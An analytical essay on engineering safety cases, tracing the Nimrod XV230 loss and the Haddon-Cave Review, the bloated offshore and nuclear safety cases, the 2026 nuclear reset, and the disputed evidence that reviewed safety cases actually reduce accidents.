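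The team checked whether the list was finished only in the narrow sense that it set out to give every remaining hazard a rating. This filled the gaps in the document but did not make the aircraft safer. Before the team assigned these ratings, a careful reader of the log could see that nobody had properly assessed the fire risk from the duct. Afterwards, the log presented that risk as one the ministry had considered and found tolerable.

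In November 2004, before the work ended, a cooling system duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call". It gave the team a reason to re-examine every entry involving hot air pipes, and H73 was the most dangerous of them.

### Thirty years without this accident

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption that everyone involved seems to have shared, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case would only record what people already knew. Someone who believes this will treat an open hazard as missing documentation and close it by completing the documents.

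Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose that fires of this kind happen at random, at an average rate of one every ten years. The chance of seeing none in 30 years is then

e^(−30/10) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

Thirty years without an accident of this kind is fairly good evidence that the fleet would lose an aircraft this way less than once a decade, but it cannot show that the risk is as low as one in a million flying hours.

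The relevant record was also shorter than 30 years, because the Nimrod had its permanent refuelling equipment only from about 1989. By the same calculation, the 16 years from then to 2005 without a fire are strong evidence only against a rate higher than about one fire every five years. The later years also differed from the earlier ones, because the aircraft were older, they were flying missions over Iraq and Afghanistan, and couplings were leaking regularly.

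The fleet had also lost aircraft in its 30 years of flying. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier losses: one from bird strikes, one from a stall at low height, and one from electrical and mechanical failures that punctured a fuel tank and started a fire the crew could not put out. These accidents had other causes, but the third showed that a fuel fire could lead to the loss of a Nimrod.

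### A team under pressure

The project team worked on the safety case while the ministry was cutting its budget and reorganising. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave traced the pressure to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The ministry branch responsible for supporting aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. Over the same period, the RAF lost its chief engineer's post and its flight safety inspectorate, and the ministry removed a layer of senior officers between Baber and the top of the airworthiness chain. Baber told Haddon-Cave he had felt "abandoned" when that happened.

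In 1998 a team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness warned the RAF of low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. It called for very attentive management of the ageing fleet. The concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting two months later as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In the years that followed, managers did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse the history of duct failures, though the safety case needed those data.

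The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but its replacement was late. Haddon-Cave thought XV230 would probably have been out of service by September of that year if the new aircraft had arrived on time.

He treated the cuts as a significant cause of the accident and a partial explanation of the team's failures, but not as an excuse. Baber and a senior colleague were preoccupied with savings targets and gave the safety case less attention than it needed. That plausibly explains why they did not reassess dozens of hazards, but it explains less well why they did not notice that BAE had left 40% of them open, since a busy manager could have found that out in an afternoon.

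### Two conclusions about safety cases

Haddon-Cave reached one conclusion about the Nimrod's safety case and another about military safety cases in general, and people often confuse the two. The first is that if the Nimrod case's authors had worked with proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified the fire risks, the ministry would have dealt with them and XV230 would not have been lost.

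There is strong evidence that competent authors would have found the danger. The hazard was already in the log, and the facts that made it serious were available from the crews, the maintenance records and the aircraft. It is less certain that the ministry would then have acted in time. Work on the case ended in 2005, so the ministry would have had between one and two years. But some possible measures were simple. The crews used the duct throughout the flight only because it supplied the cooling system, so the RAF could at least have considered shutting off that supply. Baber's evidence to the inquest also supports the conclusion. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that with later knowledge the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

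Haddon-Cave also concluded that the armed forces' whole system of safety cases had become "ineffective and wasteful". He thought it had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and listed a dozen common faults in the documents. A conclusion about the whole system needs evidence from cases other than the Nimrod's, and Aerossurance quotes him as finding the faults in "a significant proportion" of those at the ministry. This is less specific than his findings on the Nimrod, where he could name the people involved and the documents they had failed to read.

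The armed forces had a reason to keep writing safety cases if a good one would have saved XV230, and a reason to change who wrote them and how if most of their cases were poor. Haddon-Cave accepted both conclusions and wanted the ministry to keep the cases, write them in-house with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and concentrate on the risks that could kill.

### Replies from the companies and objections to the Review

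Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by role or name: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation.

BAE apologised "unreservedly" and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004 (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The apology does not address the charge that BAE staff had deliberately hidden from their customer how many hazards remained open.

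In a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE also said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. This is true of the fuel's source, since the wreckage is gone and Haddon-Cave himself left three possibilities. But the uncertainty makes little difference to his criticism of the safety case, because all three possibilities end with fuel on the same hot pipework, and H73 was the entry for that pipework. QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it.

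The coroner had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected both the accusation and the recommendation. He thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, and that the ministry had not been indifferent to safety. He also thought the coroner had misunderstood the ALARP test. Haddon-Cave had promised to issue an urgent interim report if he found anything that affected the fleet's immediate safety, and did not think he needed to.

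A different objection is that Haddon-Cave started the story too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned critique, traces the decline of airworthiness management to a policy that an RAF supply department developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. According to the critique, the organisations under the RAF's chief engineer continued the policy through the 1990s despite regular internal audit warnings about its effects. The critic alleges that Haddon-Cave had this evidence and left it out.

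Haddon-Cave's own chapter gives the critic some support. The airworthiness team's July 1998 warning of low manning and declining experience endorsed what safety surveys and visits had found over the previous two years. The cuts that followed the Strategic Defence Review cannot have caused problems that inspectors had already seen in 1996 or 1997. The decline therefore began before 1998, but this evidence does not show that it began with a particular policy ten years earlier. To check that claim, a reader would need the policy and the audits, which the critique describes but does not quote.

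The date when airworthiness began to decline affects who was responsible. Haddon-Cave singled out the two officers who ran defence logistics from 1999 to 2004, but if the decline began earlier, their predecessors and the chief engineers would share the blame. The date also affects the remedy. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing back the post of RAF chief engineer, which is less promising if airworthiness was already declining while the RAF had one.

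The critic defends Baber on similar grounds. The regulations required continuous work on a safety case, but Baber inherited none and had to commission one, so he had done more than his predecessors. This is a fair point about the years before 2001, but it is no defence against the criticism that his team approved the safety case without reading it properly.

### Military safety cases since 2010

When the Review was published, the ministry announced a new post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer, according to WiredGov. In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying, and the authority issued its own regulations in August 2011. The armed forces now had a specialist regulator separate from the teams that bought and supported the aircraft, though it was still part of the ministry.

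In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to an offshore industry conference, Haddon-Cave (2013) praised the new authority and reported that the ministry had accepted almost all of his recommendations. He had recommended that outsiders audit the authority once it was running. A panel did so in 2012 and asked for a second audit to check the authority's response. The second audit took place over 12 days in November 2014 and led to the *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014*. HSE, by contrast, had published its own evaluation of its first offshore assessments.

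The ministry turned down a proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, was still discussing the idea with nuclear engineers eight years after the Review. He had complained that people writing safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for reasons why it might not be. A new name might have reminded them to do this, but it would not have ensured that QinetiQ read BAE's reports. The Military Aviation Authority kept the old name and still defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the aircraft is safe for a given use in a given environment.

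The authority's rules deal more directly with what went wrong on the Nimrod. The person accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft must use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. The case must cover training, maintenance, people and procedures as well as the equipment, and it must stay up to date for as long as the aircraft flies. The authority's manual also distinguishes the safety case, which is the argument and all its evidence, from the safety case report, which is a summary of the case at one point in time, so a team that has only commissioned a report has not met the requirement.

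The manual also contains a checklist for reviewers. For the system for managing air safety, for example, they should ask when someone last reviewed it, what weaknesses the review found and how far the plan to correct them has got. It is harder to answer these questions just by signing a document. If someone had asked such questions about the Nimrod's hazard log, BAE or the project team would have had to mention the open entries.

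In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part of the work. The authority considers this suitable for airlines because they fly in stable and well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may fly very different missions from one year to the next, so the armed forces need a single argument that connects the design with its use. The Nimrod safety case lacked that connection where it relied on the mistaken assumption that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started.

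Better rules did not quickly produce better safety cases. The authority's auditors found that people often worked from a poor definition of a robust safety case and so understood it poorly, especially while the ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The teams that bought and supported the equipment often led the work, and they concentrated on the equipment. The authority concluded that safety cases were "all too often" collections of evidence with no clear argument linking the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Kelly had criticised cases full of fault trees for the same reason.

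The auditors also found that when safety work was late or weak, the armed forces had to manage the risks after delivery by limiting how they used the aircraft. The military buyers had a problem similar to one HSE had found offshore, where safety cases for new designs arrived too late to influence them.

The authority hired Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities, to find out why safety cases were not working better. Niteworks reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review. It recommended that the authority define how to build a safety case around an argument, make safety requirements influence what the ministry buys, and extend the rules to the staff who plan new equipment. It also recommended that the authority endorse the work at major stages of a project and before an aircraft joins the military register. The authority accepted the recommendations and,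 where appropriate, put them into RA 1205, its regulation on safety cases. Endorsement before registration gives the authority a stopping point somewhat like those in nuclear licensing, while the buyer can still change the aircraft's design or planned use.

A month after the Niteworks report, electrical faults had grounded all six of the RAF's Sentry radar aircraft. A routine inspection had found serious problems with wiring and cabin conditioning systems. According to press reports quoted by Aerossurance, wires under the floor had been arcing, which could have started a fire, and the aircraft's fire blankets were not fireproof. At a 2017 seminar on ageing military aircraft, engineers discussed the Sentry's poor wiring maintenance and its continued use of a type of insulation that had fed a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance questioned how much had improved since 2006, but credited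 the ministry's new airworthiness manager for the aircraft and the safety advisers who had begun to correct the problems.

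## Why safety cases grow long and go unread

The Nimrod project team approved a safety case that it had not read carefully, and people at the aircraft's home base did not know the document existed. Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had similar problems, and people who work with offshore and nuclear cases have made some of the same complaints. A regulator can still approve an unread safety case, but it is of little use to a shift supervisor who needs to know whether the platform may keep running with one fire pump out of service.

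### Cases of more than 1,000 pages

Shell's first offshore safety cases were 300 to 400 pages long. Companies that Burger consulted about the 2015 Regulations said some offshore cases had passed 1,000 pages by 2019. They complained that the descriptions had become more detailed and repetitive, and that the length discouraged workers from opening the documents. But one company that objected to the length mentioned a document of "300+" pages, so not every case has grown that much.

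In Burger's online surveys, a safety representative complained that size and complexity had made the safety case "almost impenetrable" to workers. Another respondent, an operator of production platforms, wrote that a company controls major hazards through its whole management system, not through "one safety case that few people read".

Burger's surveys were small. They drew 27 replies from duty holders and their trade associations, 17 from safety representatives and 14 from HSE inspectors, and many respondents skipped questions. Each of the two remarks came from one person, and Burger gave little weight to the operator's remark because no other company made the same point. The complaint about growing length had wider support. Five of the 14 duty holders who answered a question about unintended consequences said safety cases had become longer and harder to produce, and the subject came up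 again in workshops. But nobody measured how many workers had opened their safety case, and one safety representative thought workers now understood it better.

Even so, 45 of the 49 people who answered the question agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Both views can be right if a company gets much of the benefit from preparing the case, as Shell seems to have done with its first ones. But crew who join ten years later missed the preparation and have only the document.

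### Writing for the assessor

A company needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run a platform, but it can run one even if the crew finds the safety case unreadable. Authors therefore have a stronger reason to anticipate an assessor's objections than to think about the crew. One duty holder told Burger that most of the safety case was "superfluous detail" that the regulator demanded.

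The same thing happens in the nuclear industry, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). The prime minister had asked the taskforce behind the report to make nuclear regulation faster and cheaper without weakening safety. The taskforce found that companies overcomplicate their submissions to avoid being challenged. They rarely dispute what a regulator asks for because they fear delay and damage to their reputation, and many face too little competition to worry much about the cost.

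Authors may also be guessing at what the regulator wants. One company told the taskforce that it had passed up a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. An author who has to guess will usually put in too much, because a few hours' work on an unnecessary page is a smaller loss than the months of delay a missing page can cause.

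Having several regulators makes this worse. At Winfrith, a former reactor site, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years under an approved plan when a change of regulator led to the plan's withdrawal. The site company had to obtain an asbestos licence although its contractor already held one, and the two then kept duplicate records. The work itself did not change, but it started again a year late, at a cost of about £8.5m. (This was a dispute about a licence and not about a safety case, though the duplicated paperwork is of the same kind.)

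Fingleton's evidence is hard to check. He did not cite individual responses because he wanted people to speak openly, so readers cannot tell how many companies reported each problem. Companies that want cheaper regulation also have an interest in blaming the regulator for the size of their documents. Still, Fingleton blamed the companies as well, and his account fits what Lord Cullen heard about the railways. Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, later ran the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Haddon-Cave told a nuclear industry conference in 2017 that evidence to that inquiry showed train companies wrote their safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. Cullen thought a company did not need to detail every risk in its safety case and could instead name the methods it had used and say where to find the rest.

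### Paying someone else to write it

In 2009 Haddon-Cave found that military project teams routinely had safety cases written by consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and in some cases might never have seen one. The consultants wrote in back offices and called their product "bumpf". Secretaries at the consultancies prepared some of the documents. Haddon-Cave thought the consultants often made documents long to justify the invoice, or to give them what he called a "thud factor".

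A senior railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that he knew from personal experience that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Witnesses who ran railway businesses had been surprised by how much their employees could contribute. People who work with the equipment every day can correct false statements about it, and they are more likely to remember a document they helped to write.

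Fingleton describes nuclear regulators and companies that outsource much of their assessment work because safety cases have become so complicated, which supports a consulting business that profits from the complexity. In the defence nuclear programme, one contractor may be writing pages for another to assess, and neither has much reason to ask whether the submarine's crew could use them.

A company can't avoid outside help altogether. Few companies employ their own specialists in earthquakes or gas explosions, and a consultant's calculation may be the best evidence in the case. Choosing a knowledgeable author doesn't solve the problem either. BAE knew the Nimrod's design but was still wrong about how the crews used the hot air duct. The people who operate and maintain the equipment have to take part, whoever writes the safety case.

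### Text goes in and stays in

When an assessor raises a concern, the safety case usually gets longer. Only about a tenth of the notes that HSE followed up from its first offshore assessments led to changes in anything other than the document, and a typical case may have gained about five additions. Most of these additions were probably reasonable, but none of HSE's four levels of note was for asking a company to remove something.

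New rules also make safety cases longer. One company told Burger that each requirement in the 2015 Regulations had expanded its safety case, making it harder to maintain and use and leaving less money and staff for real improvements. The Regulations also required a corporate policy on major accidents, which the companies considered mostly a collection of information they already held elsewhere.

Deleting text is riskier than adding it. Anyone who cuts a paragraph has to know that no other part of the argument relies on it, and may have to explain the cut to an inspector. If an offshore operator rewrote its safety case for the 2015 Regulations, inspectors reassessed the whole case, so a company that wanted a quick decision had a good reason to leave the old text alone.

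Authors also copy old material forward. Haddon-Cave called this "archaeology". Safety cases for older military aircraft often consisted of decades-old design and compliance papers, which described the aircraft as designed, without the corrosion and wear it had since suffered. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when the aircraft was new. They advised starting with the current hazards and controls and working out where the controls fall short.

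Regulators have a few rules for removing text. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) told inspectors to expect companies to identify superseded documents and move them to an archive. This keeps the historical record without making an engineer search through it for the current limit on a pressure vessel. Archiving doesn't shorten a current document in which the same point appears four times.

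### Audits that follow the paper

Audits could in principle catch all this, but Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine how the case was produced, not what it claimed. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, made the same criticism at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. Auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

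An auditor of this kind can confirm that the authors held a hazard meeting, that the right people attended and that a manager signed the minutes, without finding out whether a fuel pipe runs beside a hot duct. These audits also create paperwork, because a company needs a record of every step to pass the next audit.

One of Fingleton's reforms could make audits less thorough. He found that several groups inside and outside the company were re-examining the same technical data in the defence nuclear programme, which made the documents longer and slower to approve. Under his proposal, the people who manage the risk would do most of the technical review. A second group would check the process and assess selected high-risk areas, and a third would check whether management arrangements were working. The regulator would be separate from all three groups.

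This would cut duplicated work, and with it duplicated documents. But two of the company's three groups of reviewers would then concentrate on process, which Holden and Haddon-Cave objected to. The main safeguard is the second group's assessment of high-risk areas, so it matters a great deal how that group chooses them. A group that relied on the ratings in the hazard log might have passed over the Nimrod's hazard H73, which the project team had rated "Tolerable". It would be better to choose areas by how bad an accident could be.

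### Starting from the answer

Haddon-Cave called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people who wrote them set out to show the aircraft was safe, which was the answer the customer or designer wanted.

This habit also makes documents longer. An author who already knows the conclusion can always add more favourable evidence and has no obvious point at which to stop, whereas engineers looking for dangers finish with a list of things to fix. Kelly described one version of this, the "apologetic" safety case, which explains at length why a part that doesn't quite work is acceptable anyway. Companies write such explanations because redesigning the part would cost too much or embarrass someone.

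Many authors now draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim, that the system is safe, in the top box and the supporting claims and evidence below it. A diagram can expose a missing link that pages of prose would hide. But Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long, and warned that people take false comfort in complexity. Kelly, who did much to develop the method, thought that the number of boxes and colours had no bearing on whether the argument was good.

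McDermid and Kelly recommended the more modest conclusion that "the risks are controlled", with a list of where they are not yet controlled well enough. Similarly, in its 2022 guide, ONR asks companies to state a case's weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary, where a busy manager will see them.

### Haddon-Cave's six principles

Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults in military safety cases in *The Nimrod Review* and proposed six principles for better ones. The principles deal fairly directly with eight of the faults:

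| Principle | Faults it addresses |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Excessive length and repetition |
| Home-grown | Routine use of consultants; too little input from crews and maintainers |
| Accessible | Cases that sit on shelves or in databases the front line cannot reach |
| Proportionate | Costs out of scale with the risk; equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language |
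| Document-light | Collections of decades-old design papers |

The other four faults are ignoring the aircraft's age, writing only to comply, auditing only the process and assuming from the start that the aircraft is safe. A short, clear document written in-house could still have all four. Better drafting does not fix an audit that checks only the process. Involving maintainers would probably help with ageing, since they see the corrosion, and Haddon-Cave hoped that the name "Risk Case" would discourage writers from assuming safety.

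He also wanted the military regulator to own a single concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by one register of risks. This conflicts with offshore and nuclear practice, in which the duty holder owns the case and the regulator judges it from outside. A regulator would find it awkward to reject a case it owned. The Military Aviation Authority's later rules avoid this problem by making the person accountable for the risk to life responsible for the case.

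### Why regulators ask for detail

Safety cases have grown partly because systems have become more complex and more tightly connected, and because certification standards now require more extensive and detailed analysis, as Wilson, Kelly and McDermid explain in *Safety Case Development*. Two of the three also advised Haddon-Cave on what was wrong with military safety cases, so they evidently saw no contradiction between this explanation and criticism of the safety cases themselves.

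The requests in ONR's 2022 guide are reasonable, but together they make a safety case long. A nuclear safety case should cover normal running, faults and severe accidents, and the staffing, training, maintenance, waste and eventual dismantling of the plant. It should also list every option the company considered for reducing risk, with reasons for any it rejected. That list takes up many pages, but without it a reviewer cannot tell whether the company overlooked a cheap improvement, and the ALARP test depends on that.

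Some of the most important problems reviewers have found were in the details of safety cases, including the links between the EPR's two protection systems and the mismatch between Rolls-Royce's fire model and its drawings. A page limit alone might have led the companies to cut the evidence reviewers needed and keep the reassuring conclusions.

An operator may need only 30 pages of a 3,000-page safety case, so a regulator should care less about total length than about whether each reader can find the part they need. ONR's answer is to arrange the documents in tiers, as Rolls-Royce has done, with a top document that makes sense on its own.

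A summary can hide problems that appear in the documents beneath it. Kelly gives the example of a diagram claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with, which refers the reader to a hazard log where this is less clear. Anyone who stopped at the top tier would learn the conclusion but not the doubts about it. Tiers work only if reviewers regularly follow a claim down to the lowest tier, as Dallas tells ONR's inspectors to do.

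### The nuclear reset of 2026

The nuclear industry has known about the problem for years. In 2014 its safety case forum published a guide to writing usable cases, with "right first time" in the title. In 2017 Haddon-Cave gave his speech at a conference on whether nuclear safety cases were fit for purpose. ONR's 2022 guide stated that a safety case existed mainly to help the company run its plant safely, that its users should help to prepare it, and that the document was not an end in itself. An appendix covered the faults Haddon-Cave had found.

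Yet in 2025 Fingleton still found safety cases growing longer, more complex and more technical, to the point where readers could miss what mattered. The safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for a nuclear project often came to tens of thousands of pages. (He listed the desire for "right first time" success among the causes of excessive caution, which cannot have pleased the authors of the 2014 guide.) He recommended a reset by March 2026 with four parts:

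- Company leaders should agree with regulators early on that simplicity is a shared aim.
- Managers should encourage their teams to challenge unnecessary steps.
- The people closest to the hazard should lead the removal of redundant checks.
- Regulators should object to added complexity.

The last of these would be the biggest change, since it would give assessors a reason to ask for less.

The government responded in 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* cites that response alongside a series of changes that ONR was making. In June ONR merged two of its guides for inspectors into one. The new guide is about 44 pages long, and one of the two it replaced was 39. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as a way to make safety cases useful again to the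 people who run the plant. ONR now describes the duty holder as the "prime user" of the case and wants authors to leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

ONR (2026) opened a consultation on its revised Safety Assessment Principles on 27 July. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* welcomes the prospect of accurate, accessible safety cases instead of "unnecessarily burdensome documentation".

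Much of this repeats what ONR was asking for in 2022, but the pressure from the government is new, and it could make safety cases better or worse. A company told to shorten its safety case can remove repetition, which takes time and an author who understands the whole argument, or it can remove evidence, which is quicker. Inspectors will need to check which one the company removed, especially if ministers judge the reset by how fast projects get approval.

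### Has any remedy worked?

No regulator has yet shown that better guidance makes safety cases shorter or gets more people to use them. It is too early to judge ONR's reset, but the armed forces have had much longer. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls that Haddon-Cave and Kelly described, but the Authority's auditors kept finding bundles of evidence with no clear argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes practice across industries as still mixed, with many cases that companies do not use effectively.

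Two reforms measurably reduced paperwork, but neither shortened the safety cases themselves. The 2005 offshore rules cut the expected number of submissions by more than half, but individual cases kept growing. ONR has shortened its guides for inspectors, which may affect what companies write if inspectors ask for less when they have less to check against.

Nobody has properly measured how much safety cases have grown or how often people use them. Burger and Fingleton relied mainly on what people told them, and neither compared the length of the same safety cases before and after a reform. Use would be easy to measure. An inspector on a platform could ask the shift supervisor to find what the safety case requires when a fire pump is out of service, and time the search.

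## The dispute over whether reviewed safety cases work

HSE persuaded one operator to replace its mooring lines, and nuclear inspectors persuaded EDF and Areva to redesign a reactor's safety systems. Whether changes like these have made accidents rarer is less clear, and engineers and lawyers have argued about it for decades. They have also argued about whether a reader can reliably find the flaws in a document written to persuade. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other. A regulator could miss many flaws and still make an industry safer, because companies fix problems before they submit a case. It could also find every flaw in a case and still not prevent an accident, because the company let its equipment deteriorate.

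### Estimated deaths on 13 installations

In its 1995 evaluation, HSE made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of safety cases on risk. Many operators had estimated each worker's yearly chance of dying in an accident, and thirteen safety cases gave that figure both before and after planned improvements to the installation. HSE multiplied each figure by the number of people who worked there and added up the results. The expected total was four deaths a year before the improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%.

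Three old platforms, which started up in 1970 and 1978, accounted for 82% of the fall in expected deaths. Expected deaths on the other ten installations, calculated from HSE's data, fell by about half, from roughly 0.9 to 0.4 a year. They fell by 60% on the newest platform, which started up in 1993, but did not fall on one small unmanned installation.

The starting figure looks too high for the industry as a whole. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if the rest had been equally dangerous, Britain would have expected

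4 ÷ 0.08 = 50 deaths a year.

That is equivalent to a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha about every three years, but Britain had suffered one in two decades of North Sea oil. Either these installations were more dangerous than most, or the operators had overestimated the risk at the start. If they had overestimated it, some of the deaths that the improvements were supposed to prevent would not have happened even without them.

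HSE argued that many of the uncertainties cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. This is reasonable when the same error affects both figures, but the operators and their contractors produced both, and they had a reason to show that the improvement plans would work. The "after" figures were also predictions, because companies had not finished making the improvements.

HSE was also cautious about attributing the fall in risk to safety cases. Operators were already modifying the three old platforms extensively, partly for commercial reasons, and companies across the industry were reducing the number of people on board. Smaller crews mean fewer possible deaths in an accident, with or without a safety case. HSE concluded that only the later record would show how far the risk had actually fallen.

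### What workers, managers and inspectors thought

Researchers from Aberdeen University asked offshore workers about safety cases for the same evaluation. They handed out questionnaires at ten of the twelve heliports that served the installations and got 1,102 replies. Of those who replied, 72% said that the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and only eight felt less confident.

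Some of this confidence rested on a misunderstanding of what a safety case is and who writes it. Almost a quarter of the workers thought it was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Misplaced confidence can do harm, as it did when the Nimrod team relied on an adviser who had not read the reports.

The workers' answers about what they had seen are more useful. Of those who had been on their installation for at least a year, 53% had noticed changes in how the company managed it since the start of 1993. About 70% of the changes workers listed had made them feel safer.

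The researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies about what had shaped their safety management systems. Nine companies said the Safety Case Regulations had directly influenced their systems. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. One manager called the arrival of the Regulations a "happy coincidence", because the company was already changing its systems, while another said the Regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". Since managers inside the companies could not agree on what the Regulations had caused, an outsider has little chance of working it out from accident statistics.

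In 2019 the law required HSE to assess whether the offshore safety case system had achieved its aim of reducing the risk of major accidents. For this part of the review, Burger relied on the survey question that 45 of 49 people had answered favourably, whether a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards:

| Group | Agreed | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holders | 20 | 21 |
| Safety representatives | 12 | 14 |
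| HSE inspectors | 13 | 14 |

From these answers, Burger concluded that the system was "fit for purpose". But the question included no alternative, and Britain had used offshore safety cases for 25 years, so many respondents may have had little else to compare them with. About 18 of the 72 companies that had moved their safety cases to the 2015 rules replied. Burger also mentions that the industry helped design the system it was judging.

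The companies' answers still deserve some weight. Companies pay for safety cases and complain about their length, so they had a reason to call the cases useless, yet only one came close to doing so. The surveys are decent evidence that people find safety cases helpful in their work, but they can't measure how many accidents the cases have prevented.

### What the accident record can show

A disaster like Piper Alpha is so rare that its absence proves little. Paterson dates the first production from Forties, one of the North Sea's largest oil fields, to 1975. About 20 years passed between then and the 1995 deadline for accepted safety cases, and 31 years have passed since. Britain had one disaster of this size in the first period and has had none in the second. Suppose that safety cases achieved nothing and the yearly danger never changed. A single disaster would then fall in the earlier period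 with a probability of

20 ÷ (20 + 31) ≈ 39%.

So Britain would have had a good chance of ending up with the same record even if the reform had been useless, though a very effective reform could also have led to it.

Everyday injuries give the best statistics because they are the most frequent events, but they are a poor guide to explosions. HSE's own forecast of the Regulations' benefits had depended heavily on ordinary accidents. Of the £2.6bn to £4.6bn it expected over 15 years, only £1.1bn would come from avoiding catastrophes. Even if HSE had been exactly right about the rest, those savings would have been little evidence of whether the Regulations made another Piper Alpha less likely.

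Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, since a large leak is the first step towards an explosion and the industry has had dozens a year. That is enough to show a trend, such as the fall that ended in 2005–06, but not what caused it. The new rules on fire, explosion and design that came into force within a few years of the safety case affect leaks, and so do the cuts companies made to maintenance in the same decade.

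Researchers cannot compare British offshore platforms with and without safety cases, because every installation had to have one by the same date. The same difficulty arises in other industries. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. On the railways, serious accidents per kilometre travelled kept falling through the years when the government privatised the network and introduced safety cases. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to sustain the trend through a chaotic period. But the trend had started before safety cases were introduced and might have continued without them.

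In the first three months of 2011, experts in each industry summarised the literature for the review. Two other experts checked each summary, and participants at a workshop discussed the results. The review found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated. A separate review of the British rules for onshore chemical plants had also found no direct evidence that those rules reduced the risk of accidents.

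Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York were among those who signed this conclusion. Both have spent much of their careers developing safety case methods, so they had strong reason to report good evidence if they could find it.

### Industries that do without safety cases

Some very safe industries do not require safety cases. Regulators certify airliners without requiring one, and airliners crash extremely rarely. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the best-known critic of safety cases, also points to the US Navy. In her testimony after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she said that the navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average before 1963, but had lost none in the 48 years since it started a strict programme called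 SUBSAFE.

She overlooked the Scorpion, a submarine that sank in 1968, but it had not completed the programme's certification. At the old rate the navy would have lost between 16 and 24 submarines in 48 years. One loss is far too few to be luck, so something the navy did must have worked. The offshore industry has no similar evidence, because its disasters were never frequent enough for it to be so noticeable if they stopped.

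The navy's approach may not suit offshore oil companies. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore system at HSE and later designed Australia's offshore safety regulator, points out that one organisation runs the submarines and has only a few classes of them, so it can write detailed rules that fit every boat. Offshore, many companies run installations that range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike usually have different equipment.

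Airliners are a harder comparison for supporters of safety cases, because airlines are numerous and aircraft designs change. But people disagree about whether aviation does without safety cases. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, uses the term for any rigorous, detailed argument that a system is acceptably safe. On that definition, the documents that manufacturers submit for certification are safety cases, and fairly good ones apart from those on software. If Ladkin is right, aviation is evidence for safety cases rather than against them. Researchers comparing accident rates would have to settle this definition before they could sort industries into those that use safety cases and those that don't.

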